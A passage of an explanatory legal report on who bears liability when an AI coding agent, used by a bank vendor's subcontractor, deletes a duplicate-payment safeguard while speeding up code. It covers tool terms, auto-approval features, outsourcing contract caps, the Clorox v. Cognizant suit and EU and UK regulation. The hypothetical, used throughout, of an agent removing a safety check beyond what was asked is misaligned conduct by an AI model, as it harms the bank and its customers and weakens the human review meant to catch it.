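Farrag and Saber advise readers to weigh their main result against this record, in which three of eight claims survived. The main result has more support than the original claims had, because Saber reread the tools' documentation and found no exception. The study covers only what companies publish, and a tool may keep records or enforce checks that its documentation does not mention.

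### When the tool approves the change

Cursor's terms leave evaluation to the user, but the product can approve changes itself. Farrag and Saber describe its PR Routing & Approval feature, for which the customer sets approval criteria and a maximum risk level. The feature estimates the risk of each pull request and, based on that estimate, the customer's policies and the findings of AI reviewers, either approves the change or routes it to reviewers. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs human attention. Cursor cautions in its documentation that the feature does not replace a full code review.

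In the bank's chain, the feature could approve the deletion if it scored below the threshold and no AI reviewer objected. The only human judgement behind that approval might be a risk level that someone chose months earlier. The subcontractor would still bear all the risk under the terms.

Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction. On an ordinary reading of the contract, users remain responsible for the evaluation even when they delegate it to the provider's own product. But the approval looks the same in the record whether a person or the product judged the change, so nobody can use it to confirm that the user evaluated the change.

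Customers apparently have to turn the feature on, but Cursor does not state the default, so Farrag and Saber inferred it. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, that lets administrators allow Copilot's review feature to approve pull requests.

### What a model provider's testing covers

The model provider's tests and any outside audits of the company don't examine the bank's payments module, so they don't make any of this checking unnecessary for the subcontractor. Providers typically test how well a model completes sample programming tasks and whether it assists with dangerous requests. Outside auditors may also examine the company. The audits that OpenAI shares with customers on request, for example, cover its security policies, procedures and controls.

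A test score is an average across sample tasks. Suppose a model completes 99 per cent of them correctly and does equally well on the subcontractor's 200 changes a week. About two changes a week would still be faulty, and no one could tell from the score which ones. The model might also do worse on the bank's module if that module differs from the samples or if the engineers give poor instructions.

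Many programming benchmarks grade a change by running tests on it. A benchmark with no test for duplicate payments would count the deletion as a success, just as the bank's automated checks did. The model may also change after the provider has tested it. OpenAI's agreement allows the company to update the service periodically and requires it to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do.

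### Whether the terms are reasonable

Providers have a good argument for leaving this check to customers. They don't know the specification or the system the code will run in, so they cannot tell that a slow comparison of recent payments is a safeguard. The customer decides what the code is for and how thoroughly to test it. Providers would also struggle to fund full liability at current prices, since one loss like the bank's would use up a year's revenue from hundreds of subscriptions. Cursor states that it would not offer its service on these terms without the liability limits.

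Critics can reply that customers cannot inspect the model. Treude observes that the terms assume users can validate output, although validation becomes harder as automation increases. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that Cursor added a description of AI's limitations to its terms in June 2025, including errors and failures on complex tasks. General warnings like this do little to help, because an engineer with 200 changes to read cannot tell from them which to read first.

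This objection is only partly convincing for code, because the subcontractor can read and test code without inspecting the model. It is stronger for faults that recur across many customers. If a model tended to remove slow safety checks, its provider could more easily notice the pattern than a customer who saw one odd change. The providers' argument is also weaker when they sell approval features, because they have then designed part of the evaluation.

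### Who the user is

In the bank's chain, the "customer" or "user" is the subcontractor, because it accepted the terms. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which cover Devin, allow only the company that accepts them and its authorised users to use the service, for internal business purposes. That company is responsible for all uses. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* grants access to the customer and its affiliates. The bank is not a party to either agreement, so it would ordinarily have no rights or duties under them.

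If different companies make the tool and the model, the tool provider is the model provider's customer. The model provider's terms require the tool provider to evaluate output, and the tool provider's terms place a similar duty on the subcontractor. Neither provider's terms extend the duty beyond the subcontractor. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor puts a tool and a family of models in the same corporate group, which may remove one of these contracts, but the duty still ends with the subcontractor.

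Anthropic's customers must judge whether output suits their own use case, but the subcontractor may not know enough to do this fully. To the subcontractor, suitable output might mean a faster module that passes its tests and satisfies the vendor, even if the module no longer meets the bank's needs.

The bank is unlikely to receive a warning either. Anthropic requires its customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in output without checking them. That notice doesn't cover software defects, and a bank that receives finished code may not count as a user. Even the subcontractor's engineers may be unaware of the duty to evaluate output, since Treude notes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account.

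The bank can ask the vendor which coding tools its subcontractors use and under what terms. If it doesn't ask, and the vendor passes those terms through as Mottau and McNamara warn, the bank may first learn of them from its own contract. It could then be responsible for evaluating code that it has never seen and that came from a tool it did not choose.

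## Who pays under the contracts when delivered code fails?

The bank's only contract is with the vendor, so any claim for the $9 million starts there. The vendor can then claim against the subcontractor, and the subcontractor against the tool provider. Each claim falls under a separate contract with its own definition of a fault and its own limit on liability.

Most outsourcing contracts are confidential, but vendors that sell to the British government through G-Cloud, its purchasing scheme for cloud services, publish their standard terms. Three examples from January 2026 are Cognizant's *G-Cloud 15 Master Services Agreement*, Accenture's *G-Cloud 15 Terms & Conditions* (2026) and Capgemini's *Projects and Consulting General Terms of Business* (2026). They show roughly what vendors propose before negotiation, and a large bank could probably negotiate better terms.

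### From a fault to a claim

Cognizant promises that during the warranty period each deliverable will match its specification, which describes what the software must do, in all material respects. If the bank's specification covers speed and payment formats but not duplicates, the module may still match it after the deletion. The bank would then have to rely on a more general promise, made by both Cognizant and Accenture, to work with reasonable care. It could argue that a careful engineer finds out what a step in a payments system is for before letting an agent delete it.

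The bank also has to act quickly. A client that stays silent can lose the right to reject a delivery within days.

| | Cognizant | Accenture | Capgemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When silence counts as acceptance | 5 working days after delivery, unless the parties set another date | 10 business days after delivery | 14 days after the vendor reports that the work is ready |
| Whether live use counts as acceptance | Yes | No such rule | Yes |
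| Faults that the client finds later | Vendor repairs them if the client reports them within 30 days of acceptance | Vendor redoes the work if the client reports them within 90 days of the work | Client can make no claim, with a few exceptions |

Suppose the subcontractor makes the change on 2 February, the release goes live on 2 March, and the first connection drops on 20 April. Cognizant's warranty would have ended on 1 April. Accenture's would last until early May, although that period began a month before anyone used the software. Capgemini's terms would have ended most of the bank's claims the day the release went live. Such short periods suit faults that show up at once, but a missing safeguard may do no harm until the rare event it would have guarded against occurs.

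Even a client that claims in time may get only a repair. If a deliverable doesn't match its specification, the client's sole remedy under Cognizant's terms is commercially reasonable efforts to fix it. An engineer might restore the duplicate check in an hour, but the bank would still be $9 million short. The sole-remedy limit doesn't apply to the separate promise of reasonable care, so the bank's lawyers would probably argue that the vendor was careless. The vendor's lawyers would reply that the claim concerns the same defect, so the limit still applies.

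### Caps, exclusions and relief

The liability cap then limits a claim for money. Cognizant caps its total liability for a year at the fees the client paid in that year. It also caps liability for each statement of work, a separately agreed piece of work, at what the client had paid for that piece when the breach happened. The cap is therefore lower for a fault early in a project than for the same fault near the end. Accenture caps its liability at the fees for the 12 months before the event, or at the total fees if the piece of work is shorter than that.

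Both vendors' contracts exclude any recovery for lost profits and indirect losses. Cognizant's also excludes "economic loss", whether direct or indirect. A vendor could argue that this covers money paid out twice, and if it won, the bank would recover nothing. The bank would answer that such a broad reading makes the promise of careful work almost worthless.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) more broadly criticizes technology contracts for usually excluding the losses that faulty agents are most likely to cause, for example when a coding agent deletes a database. The article is about companies that buy AI tools, but Cognizant's services terms also exclude lost and corrupted data.

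Exceptions lift the liability cap for certain wrongs. Neither vendor limits its liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by negligence. Accenture also does not cap its liability for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving personal data, which have a separate cap of the same size. None of these exceptions helps the bank, whose loss was purely financial. It would need an exception for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), which neither set of terms has.

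Finally, a vendor can escape liability if the client caused the failure. Under Cognizant's terms, the vendor is not liable for the consequences of following instructions from the client's staff. That defence looks weak here, because the bank's staff asked for faster payments but never asked anyone to remove a safeguard. The vendor has a better defence if the statement of work assumed that the bank had documented all its business rules, because a false assumption also relieves Cognizant of liability. Capgemini's terms are more measured and relieve the vendor only to the extent that the client's own acts or omissions led to the failure.

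### Dividing the bank's $9 million

Suppose every cap equals one year's fees, every claim succeeds and the whole loss counts. The vendor owes the bank $6 million, and the bank bears the remaining $3 million. The vendor recovers $600,000 from the subcontractor and bears $5.4 million. The subcontractor recovers at most $40,000 from the tool provider and bears $560,000.

The result depends on the contract's wording. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing from the first row. All figures are in millions of dollars.

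| Terms | Bank | Vendor | Subcontractor | Tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cap is one year's fees | 3.00 | 5.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| The tool provider owes nothing, having promised nothing about its output | 3.00 | 5.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $4 million of the loss is lost business, which the contracts exclude | 4.00 | 4.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| The speed-up was a separate $50,000 job with its own cap | 8.95 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
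| The vendor was grossly negligent, and its cap has an exception for that | 0 | 8.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| The same exception applies to the subcontractor too | 0 | 0 | 8.96 | 0.04 |
| The bank lost its claim by accepting the release | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the more realistic version of the first because the providers' terms disclaim the quality of the output. In the fourth row, the same deletion costs the vendor $5.4 million if it falls under the main maintenance contract and nothing if the bank ordered the speed-up separately.

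In the first row, the vendor bears 60 per cent of the loss, well above the share of about 22 per cent at which careful review became worth its cost in the earlier calculation. But the subcontractor, whose engineers are best placed to review the code, bears only about 6 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a $200 review saves the subcontractor $56, so on a fixed fee it would skip the review unless the vendor paid for it or insisted on it. The vendor has good reason to do either, if it realises that the subcontractor isn't already reviewing the code.

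A small subcontractor that earns $600,000 a year from this work is unlikely to be able to pay the almost $9 million in the sixth row. If it could pay only $1 million before it failed, the vendor would bear the other $8 million. Even the $560,000 in the first row is 93 per cent of the subcontractor's annual fee.

Insurance could fill some of this gap. Professional liability insurance covers a firm's mistakes in its work for clients, within the policy's limits and exclusions. A vendor that counts on its subcontractor's policy needs to know whether the policy excludes AI-written work, or covers it only when a person has reviewed it. If the insurer refuses the claim and the subcontractor cannot pay, the vendor bears the loss. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends settling in advance who absorbs or insures the difference between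 what AI providers will cover and what the client could lose. The American law firm wrote it for companies that hire an integrator to build AI agents into their business, but the bank's chain has the same kind of gap.

### Clorox v. Cognizant

A lawsuit in California shows how much an exception to a cap can be worth. It concerns a help desk and not code.

According to Clorox's account, which a lawyer summarises in SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025), Cognizant began running the bleach maker's service desk under a 2013 agreement. Clorox says it sent Cognizant updated rules for password-reset requests in February 2023, and that Cognizant confirmed it had put them into practice. On 11 August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk and asked for access. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three conversations, according to Insurance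 Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*. In one, the caller claims to have no password and the support worker replies, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" Clorox alleges that this happened repeatedly and that Cognizant then hampered the clean-up, for example by not deactivating certain accounts.

Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 for $380 million plus punitive damages. About $50 million of the claim is for the clean-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* gives some support for this amount, reporting that Clorox had told the American securities regulator of $49 million in expenses from the incident by the end of 2023. The remaining $330 million or so is for products that Clorox could not ship, and services contracts typically exclude lost trade.

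Cognizant replied that it "did not manage cybersecurity for Clorox". In a statement in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, it said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and called Clorox's own security system inept.

TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Gross negligence matters most for the money because the 2013 agreement capped damages and ruled out consequential ones, except for gross negligence and duties about data, according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge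 dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the case proceed. The judge also declined to strike out the $380 million damages claim at that stage. The ruling did not decide whether Cognizant had been grossly negligent or whether Clorox could prove its losses. There appears to have been no verdict or settlement since.

The written exception may matter less in California. Wilson Elser, another American law firm, notes that the state's Supreme Court does not allow a contract to limit liability for intentional wrongs or gross negligence. If another jurisdiction's law governs the contract, the parties may have only the exceptions they negotiated.

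The bank's vendor could copy Cognizant's defence and say the bank hired it to maintain a module, not to guarantee the safety of payments. The bank would need a contract that makes checking part of the vendor's job. It might also have to explain what checks it made itself. Similarly, the lawyer writing in SecurityInfoWatch asks whether Clorox had any procedure for confirming that Cognizant had adopted the new rules.

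Gross negligence would be harder to show in a code review than on a help desk. Clorox has recordings of the calls, but the bank would have only a list of approvals, and missing one fault among many is ordinary human error. The bank's case would be much stronger if the vendor had promised that a person would read every change to the payments code and the vendor's managers knew that nobody did.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

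By default, a vendor's use of AI changes very little about who pays when code fails. The acceptance, warranty and liability clauses in Cognizant's G-Cloud terms do not mention AI, so a vendor on such terms makes the same promises about a code change whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote it.

Suppliers have already paid for AI mistakes in other kinds of work. In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a report that contained AI errors. But a refund doesn't cover the client's losses from relying on the work. Even if the bank's vendor refunded a full year's fees, the bank would still be $3 million short.

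Clients who want more than the default usually start by asking which tools the vendor uses. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, a guide from a company that sells contract software, includes a sample clause favouring the buyer that requires the supplier to list its AI systems within 30 days of the contract's start. The supplier must also give 60 days' notice before deploying a new one that will process the client's data or materially affect the service. According to the guide, suppliers resist listing every tool because of the paperwork and because competitors might learn from the list. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, from the management consultancy Bain, lets the firm use AI tools with client information "without further disclosure or consent", as long as it doesn't use the client's confidential information to train public models.

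An ordinary consent clause may not cover a coding agent. Cognizant must get the client's consent before it embeds third-party software in a deliverable or installs it in the client's systems. If an agent runs on the subcontractor's computers and only its code is delivered, the agent itself is neither embedded nor installed.

Disclosure alone would not have saved the duplicate check, so some lawyers want clients to have a say in the choice of tools. Solicitors Journal, in guidance for lawyers who advise banks and insurers, recommends that clients have a right to approve or reject particular tools and that vendors report any incorrect AI output that ends up in a deliverable. Mayer Brown suggests a less restrictive method, in which the vendor can use any tool that is on an agreed list, that the client already uses, or that meets the client's stated requirements. Any other tool needs approval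 within a set time, and the contract states how liability changes if the vendor uses one without approval.

These controls deal with data and security better than with faults. Even if the subcontractor's agent had been on every approved list, it could still have deleted the check.

A clause that requires human review addresses the problem more directly, but it can shift liability to the client. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, published in September 2026, proposes that the vendor should not be liable where a claim results from the client's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review before anyone acts on a deliverable. Liability can therefore depend on which side has to do the review. If the contract requires an engineer at the subcontractor to approve each payments change, approving one without reading it is a breach by the vendor's side. If it requires the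 bank's staff to review each release before it goes live, the bank may have taken on the risk of any fault they fail to look for.

Solicitors Journal warns that when a vendor uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the client can no longer treat the vendor's checks as an independent safeguard. Even a second AI system can miss the first one's mistakes because it is prone to the same ones, a problem known as common-mode error.

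Lawyers also disagree about whether the agent is a tool or its model provider is a subcontractor. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, the vendor needs no permission to use it and answers for the result as its own work. If the model provider is a subcontractor, the bank may have a right to refuse it and to impose terms on it. Solicitors Journal would decide by how heavily the service depends on AI, and would revisit the question during the contract because vendors change how they work. An agent that suggests a few lines to an engineer is plainly a tool, but one that plans, writes and submits most of the changes to a module is doing what the bank thought it was paying people to do. Either way, the vendor should still be liable to the bank for faulty code, but the classification affects how much the bank can find out and forbid beforehand.

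### Putting the risk on whoever has control

As Morgan Lewis presents the client's argument, the vendor should pay because it chose to use AI, picked the models and is best placed to test what they produce. The client also argues that the usual warranty should cover a security hole whether an agent or a programmer wrote it.

Vendors answer that AI output is probabilistic and depends heavily on what the client supplies and how the client uses the result. They also argue that unlimited liability for an AI error, perhaps one that appears long after delivery, can be far out of proportion to the fee. That is a fair argument for a cap, but it doesn't justify excusing the vendor entirely. The point about client inputs is stronger, although it was just as true when people wrote code from vague requests.

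Lawyers at Morgan Lewis propose separating the risk of producing the deliverable from the risk of using it. The vendor would answer for meeting the specification, using approved tools and testing properly. The client would answer for the data and instructions it supplies, for changes it makes after delivery, and for using the software outside its agreed purpose. In their coding example, the vendor pays for a vulnerability present in the code as delivered and tested, and the client bears the risk if it deploys the code in an untested environment or modifies it without retesting it. Ordinary defects would stay under the general liability cap, with repair as the first remedy.

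This makes it reasonably clear, at least initially, that the vendor pays for the bank's loss up to its cap, because the code was faulty on delivery and the bank had not changed it. The vendor could object that the bank never mentioned in its instructions that payments get resent. The bank could reply that the vendor's side could have found the safeguard in the code.

The proposal's principle of giving the risk to the party "best positioned to understand, control, and mitigate it" is harder to apply. In this chain, the bank understood why duplicates were dangerous, the subcontractor controlled the merge, and the vendor could have mitigated the risk by testing the whole release. A fourth company, the tool provider, may also have had some control over the cause through its standing instructions to the agent.

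Suppose the model provider updates its model, and agents that used to leave slow checks alone begin to delete them. The bank, the vendor and the subcontractor had no part in the update. Lawyers at Mayer Brown also favour matching responsibility to control, but they concede that this will often be difficult because many causes lie outside any one party's complete control. Their examples include changes to third-party models and undocumented process rules, and the duplicate check was one such rule.

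They resolve this by also asking who could have prevented the failure. A company that selects the tools and designs the workflow should answer for the result, at least where reasonable design, monitoring or fallback arrangements would have avoided the harm. This test works better for code than for an agent that acts directly on live systems, because someone can examine a code change before it takes effect. The vendor's side still pays after the model update under this test, because someone who knew payments systems could have noticed the deletion when reading the code.

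Some faults would get past any reasonable check, and the proposal does not cover them. If nobody broke a promise, the bank bears the loss. A contract can change that only by naming in advance who bears such losses. Vendors will want to charge for taking on the risk, which neither side can yet estimate well, as Mayer Brown acknowledges.

Mayer Brown would also require a vendor that seeks relief by blaming the client to show that it reported the problem promptly, tried to limit the effect, carried on with the rest of the work and completed an analysis confirming that the client's lapse caused the failure. The bank's vendor would struggle to show that it reported the problem promptly, because nobody asked the bank what the slow step was for.

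SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), written by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright for a British society of technology lawyers, points out that outsourcing contracts commonly require the supplier to find the root cause of a breach and fix it, but an AI system may be too opaque for anyone to find the cause. This concern applies only partly to generated code. The repository shows which lines the agent deleted and when, which is enough to restore the check. It does not show why the agent deleted them or whether it will do so again in another module.

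### Why flow-down clauses weaken at the model provider

The subcontractor may accept a flow-down clause, such as one that lets the bank audit the work, because it needs the $600,000 a year it gets from the vendor.

It is much less likely to succeed one step further down, where the subcontractor spends $40,000 a year on its coding agent and has nothing to bargain with. SCL observes that even large vendors may have little leverage over the big model providers, and so may pass the providers' terms straight on to the client.

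The bank could refuse any vendor that uses a provider on such terms, but the leading providers all offer similar terms. The lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright think contracts may develop two sets of rules, giving clients little control over the companies that run the AI and more over everyone else. They note that regulated industries such as finance already do something like this.

Solicitors Journal suggests, as a minimum, that a vendor should never owe its client less than the AI provider owes the vendor, and that a client should reconsider a vendor whose upstream contracts prevent it from accepting proper liability. The first recommendation requires very little of the vendor when the provider owes at most $40,000 and promises nothing about the output. The second is stronger, because it makes the vendor choose between bearing the liability it can't pass on to the provider and losing the work.

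The bank can replace some of what it loses here. It can require the subcontractor to have someone read the code and to provide records of that review, without auditing the model provider. But it cannot easily get advance warning of changes to the model. Solicitors Journal recommends a minimum notice period, a chance to test the new version and a right to postpone its use. A vendor can promise these only if its own provider gives notice and keeps the old version running.

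The bank could also buy the coding agent itself and let the vendor's engineers use it, the arrangement Mayer Brown assumes for its integration projects. The bank would then have a contract with the tool provider and could see the terms before anyone wrote code. But this would also give the vendor a new defence. If the bank made the vendor use the tool against its advice and the tool failed, the vendor would ask for relief and would have a good case under the principle of control.

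## Which legal duties apply whatever the contracts say?

Companies can divide losses among themselves by contract, but a contract cannot remove the duties that legislation imposes. In the bank's chain, those duties fall mainly on the company that markets the software and on the bank. They apply equally whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

Several of the European rules are new, and some have not yet taken effect.

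| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Apply from 11 December 2027 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026, for products put on the market after that date |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force since 17 January 2025 |
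| AI Act, duties on makers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A company that outsources all its programming and sells the result under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer.

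Other companies can become manufacturers by assembling components into a new product or by substantially modifying an existing one, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. An update that increases the security risk can be substantial even if it changes only a few lines. For example, a two-line speed improvement that removed a login check might qualify.

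Manufacturers must take care that components from other companies do not make the product less secure. The Act's preamble suggests some checks:

- Does the component carry the CE marking, with which its maker declares that it meets EU rules?
- Does it receive regular security updates?
- Do public databases list known vulnerabilities in it?
- Does it pass additional security tests?

A module that a subcontractor wrote for a single client probably has no CE marking and no entry in a public database, so only the tests are likely to reveal much about it. None of the suggested checks requires anyone to read the code.

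These duties last much longer than the 30-day and 90-day warranties in the vendors' standard terms. A manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. It must also keep testing the product, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests without reviewing them is not enough. National authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state and does not compensate a client that has lost money.

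### Whether custom-built software is covered

A bank that writes software only for its own use is generally outside the Act, because it never puts the software on the market. In the bank's chain, however, a vendor supplies the software for payment. Having only one customer does not exempt the vendor, because the Act covers one-off products as well as mass-produced ones.

The Act makes some allowance for products tailor-made for a particular purpose and a particular business user. The two sides can explicitly agree to vary two of the requirements, on secure default settings and free security updates. Sorena's *Tailor made products*, a compliance vendor's summary of the Commission's FAQ, gives the example of software built for one business user's specific needs. A standard customer-management system with small adjustments does not qualify.

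It is less clear how this applies to outsourcing. OSADL, a German cooperative for industrial users of open-source software, distinguishes an independent contractor from one that merely adds capacity to the client's development team. A vendor that delivers finished releases for a fixed price looks like an independent contractor. If its engineers work by the hour under the bank's direction, the bank could argue that it is building software for its own use. The Act would then apply differently to the same code depending on how the companies organised the work.

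The bank may also be a manufacturer. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) count a downloadable mobile app as a product, but not a standalone online service. A product also includes any remote processing it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. If customers pay through an app with the bank's name on it, the payments module might count as part of that app. The bank would then have a manufacturer's duties for code that the subcontractor's agent wrote.

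The Act doesn't regulate every step of programming. According to Orrick, the systems that run a manufacturer's automated checks do not count as remote processing. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), which preceded the final guidance, adds that sharing unfinished code for testing or review does not put it on the market. The agent's pull request would therefore create no separate duty, but the manufacturer must still answer for the finished product's security.

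### Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

Manufacturers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours of learning of one. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. According to Sorena, this duty also covers products that were on the market before the rest of the Act applies.

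The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The bank's duplicate payments happened by accident, so they did not involve an exploited vulnerability. If a criminal had learned to break connections in order to receive payments twice, the manufacturer would have had to send a warning within a day.

Even accidents can require a report. Manufacturers must also warn of severe incidents that affect a product's security within 24 hours, and must state whether they suspect malice. The duplicate payments might count if they showed that the software could no longer protect the integrity of important data or functions. DORA requires banks to report major technology incidents to their financial regulators, whether or not they were deliberate, and the bank's $9 million failure could well qualify.

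The manufacturer's 24 hours begin when it becomes aware of the attack or incident, but a subcontractor may find out first. A vendor that counts as the manufacturer therefore needs a flow-down clause requiring its subcontractors to report any attack or incident to it immediately.

### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, so injured people have a right to compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act notes that a missing security update can also make a manufacturer liable.

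The Directive replaces a 1985 law that defined products as movable goods, which left lawyers arguing about whether software counted. The new definition explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. In that respect it is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The Directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, though an insurer that has paid them can take over the claim. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and anything used only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses.

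The bank cannot use the Directive to recover its $9 million, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A customer who missed a rent payment because the bank had paid someone else twice would have no claim under the Directive either.

If an agent had instead deleted a dose limit from an infusion pump's software and a patient had been injured, the patient could claim against the pump's manufacturer, and also against the subcontractor if its module was the defective component. If the software was so complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, a court could presume the defect if the patient showed it was likely.

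No contract can exclude the patient's claim. A manufacturer that pays the claim can normally try to recover the money from the maker of the defective component. If that maker is a small software company, the manufacturer can agree in advance, by contract, not to.

### Banks and their suppliers

DORA makes a bank fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations even when a vendor runs its technology. The contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract services that support critical or important functions, and on what conditions. Those functions would almost certainly include payments.

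Supplementary rules from 2025 require the bank to assess, before it allows subcontracting, whether the vendor can choose and supervise subcontractors properly. The vendor must announce material changes early enough for the bank to object, and the bank can end the contract if the vendor goes ahead anyway.

These rules focus on subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service. The company that maintains the payments module is probably one of them. The provider of its coding agent may not be, since engineers could keep the module running without the agent for a while. The bank could therefore have a say over the subcontractor without having any over the coding agent.

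Of the laws in this section, DORA comes closest to requiring someone to examine the code. The bank must make sure that changes to its systems are recorded, tested, approved and verified. Detailed rules from 2024 require source code reviews and, where feasible, analysis of suppliers' code before it goes live. But the rules describe these reviews in terms of static and dynamic testing, which means scanning the code and running it. A bank might satisfy the rules with automated tools that would miss the deleted check, because the remaining code contained no obvious flaw.

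EU supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical technology providers, including large services vendors such as Accenture, Capgemini and TCS, but none of the specialist AI laboratories. This direct oversight does not extend to small subcontractors.

In Britain, too, a bank stays fully responsible for critical functions that it outsources. Reed and colleagues report that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm to have its supplier agree to disclose anything that may materially affect the supplier's work, to cooperate with the regulator, and to give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial clients. A regulator can therefore win concessions for a whole industry when one bank might not get them alone.

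Solicitors Journal lists the Prudential Regulation Authority's outsourcing policy, SS2/21, among the rules that banks must consider. Under this policy, a bank should allow a supplier to subcontract further only if the subcontractor grants rights of access and audit equivalent to those the supplier grants. British rules also make senior managers personally responsible for their areas. Regulators fined TSB itself when a software migration failed.

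In practice, this responsibility is less absolute than it sounds. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure if a firm followed their guidance and had sensible controls. They place the resulting standard somewhere between reasonable care and an absolute duty. They also point out that firms have an awkward incentive to monitor their AI less, because close monitoring creates evidence of what they knew and makes it harder to claim ignorance.

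Britain can also designate suppliers as critical third parties if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves annually, rehearse incidents and submit to review by the regulators. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. Designation would help regulators prepare for an outage at a model provider, but it would not make anyone responsible for reviewing the bank's code.

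### How far the AI Act reaches coding agents

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Its list of high-risk uses does not include writing payments software, so the subcontractor's coding agent is not ordinarily a high-risk system.

If the agent were a high-risk system, the subcontractor would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep logs, and suspend use when it had reason to think the agent posed a serious risk. These duties would fit the bank's case well, but they apply only to users of high-risk systems. If the agent helped to build a credit-scoring system, the high-risk duties would apply to the credit-scoring system. The company that put that system on the market would have to show that it met the requirements, whoever or whatever had written the code.

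In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August that year. The duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys, start on 2 August 2028. The delay changes little for an ordinary coding agent, because these duties would not have covered it.

The Act does apply to the model behind the agent. Makers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and give information to companies that build products on them, including the tool provider. But Reed and colleagues note that this information only has to be general. It might describe known weaknesses in how the model writes code, but it would not tell the subcontractor that a particular comparison of recent payments was a safeguard.

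### Suppliers to the American government

From 2022, the White House budget office told US agencies to have software suppliers sign a statement that they followed certain secure development practices, including protecting the systems on which they build software and checking for vulnerabilities. Suppliers did not have to state on the standard form whether a person had read each change.

In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement and left each agency to decide, based on the risk, what assurance it needs. Agencies can still use the form, and a supplier that knowingly signs a false one may be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

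Terms on AI are newer. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing agreements for the whole government, proposed a contract clause that would make contractors disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract and take responsibility for their AI suppliers' compliance. Instructions to agencies from December 2025 also require contract terms on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models, but those terms have little to do with faults in code.

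None of this applies to a private bank's software. But American banking regulators said in 2023 guidance that using another company does not reduce a bank's own responsibility, which is much the same principle as in the European rules.

### Who owes what in the bank's case

Suppose the bank serves customers in the EU and Britain. The table shows what each company would owe once all the European rules apply.

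| Company | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Refunds for payments that customers did not authorise | Its customers |
| Bank | Control over outsourced work, records and testing of changes, and reports of major technology incidents | Its financial regulators |
| Bank, if the module counts as part of its app | Secure software and reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Users and public authorities |
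| Vendor, if it markets the software under its own name | Secure software and reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Users and public authorities |
| Subcontractor | Nothing specific under these laws, unless it markets its module or the module injures someone | No one in this case |
| Tool provider | Security of the coding agent itself, if customers install it | Users and public authorities |
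| Model provider | General information about the model | The tool provider and public authorities |

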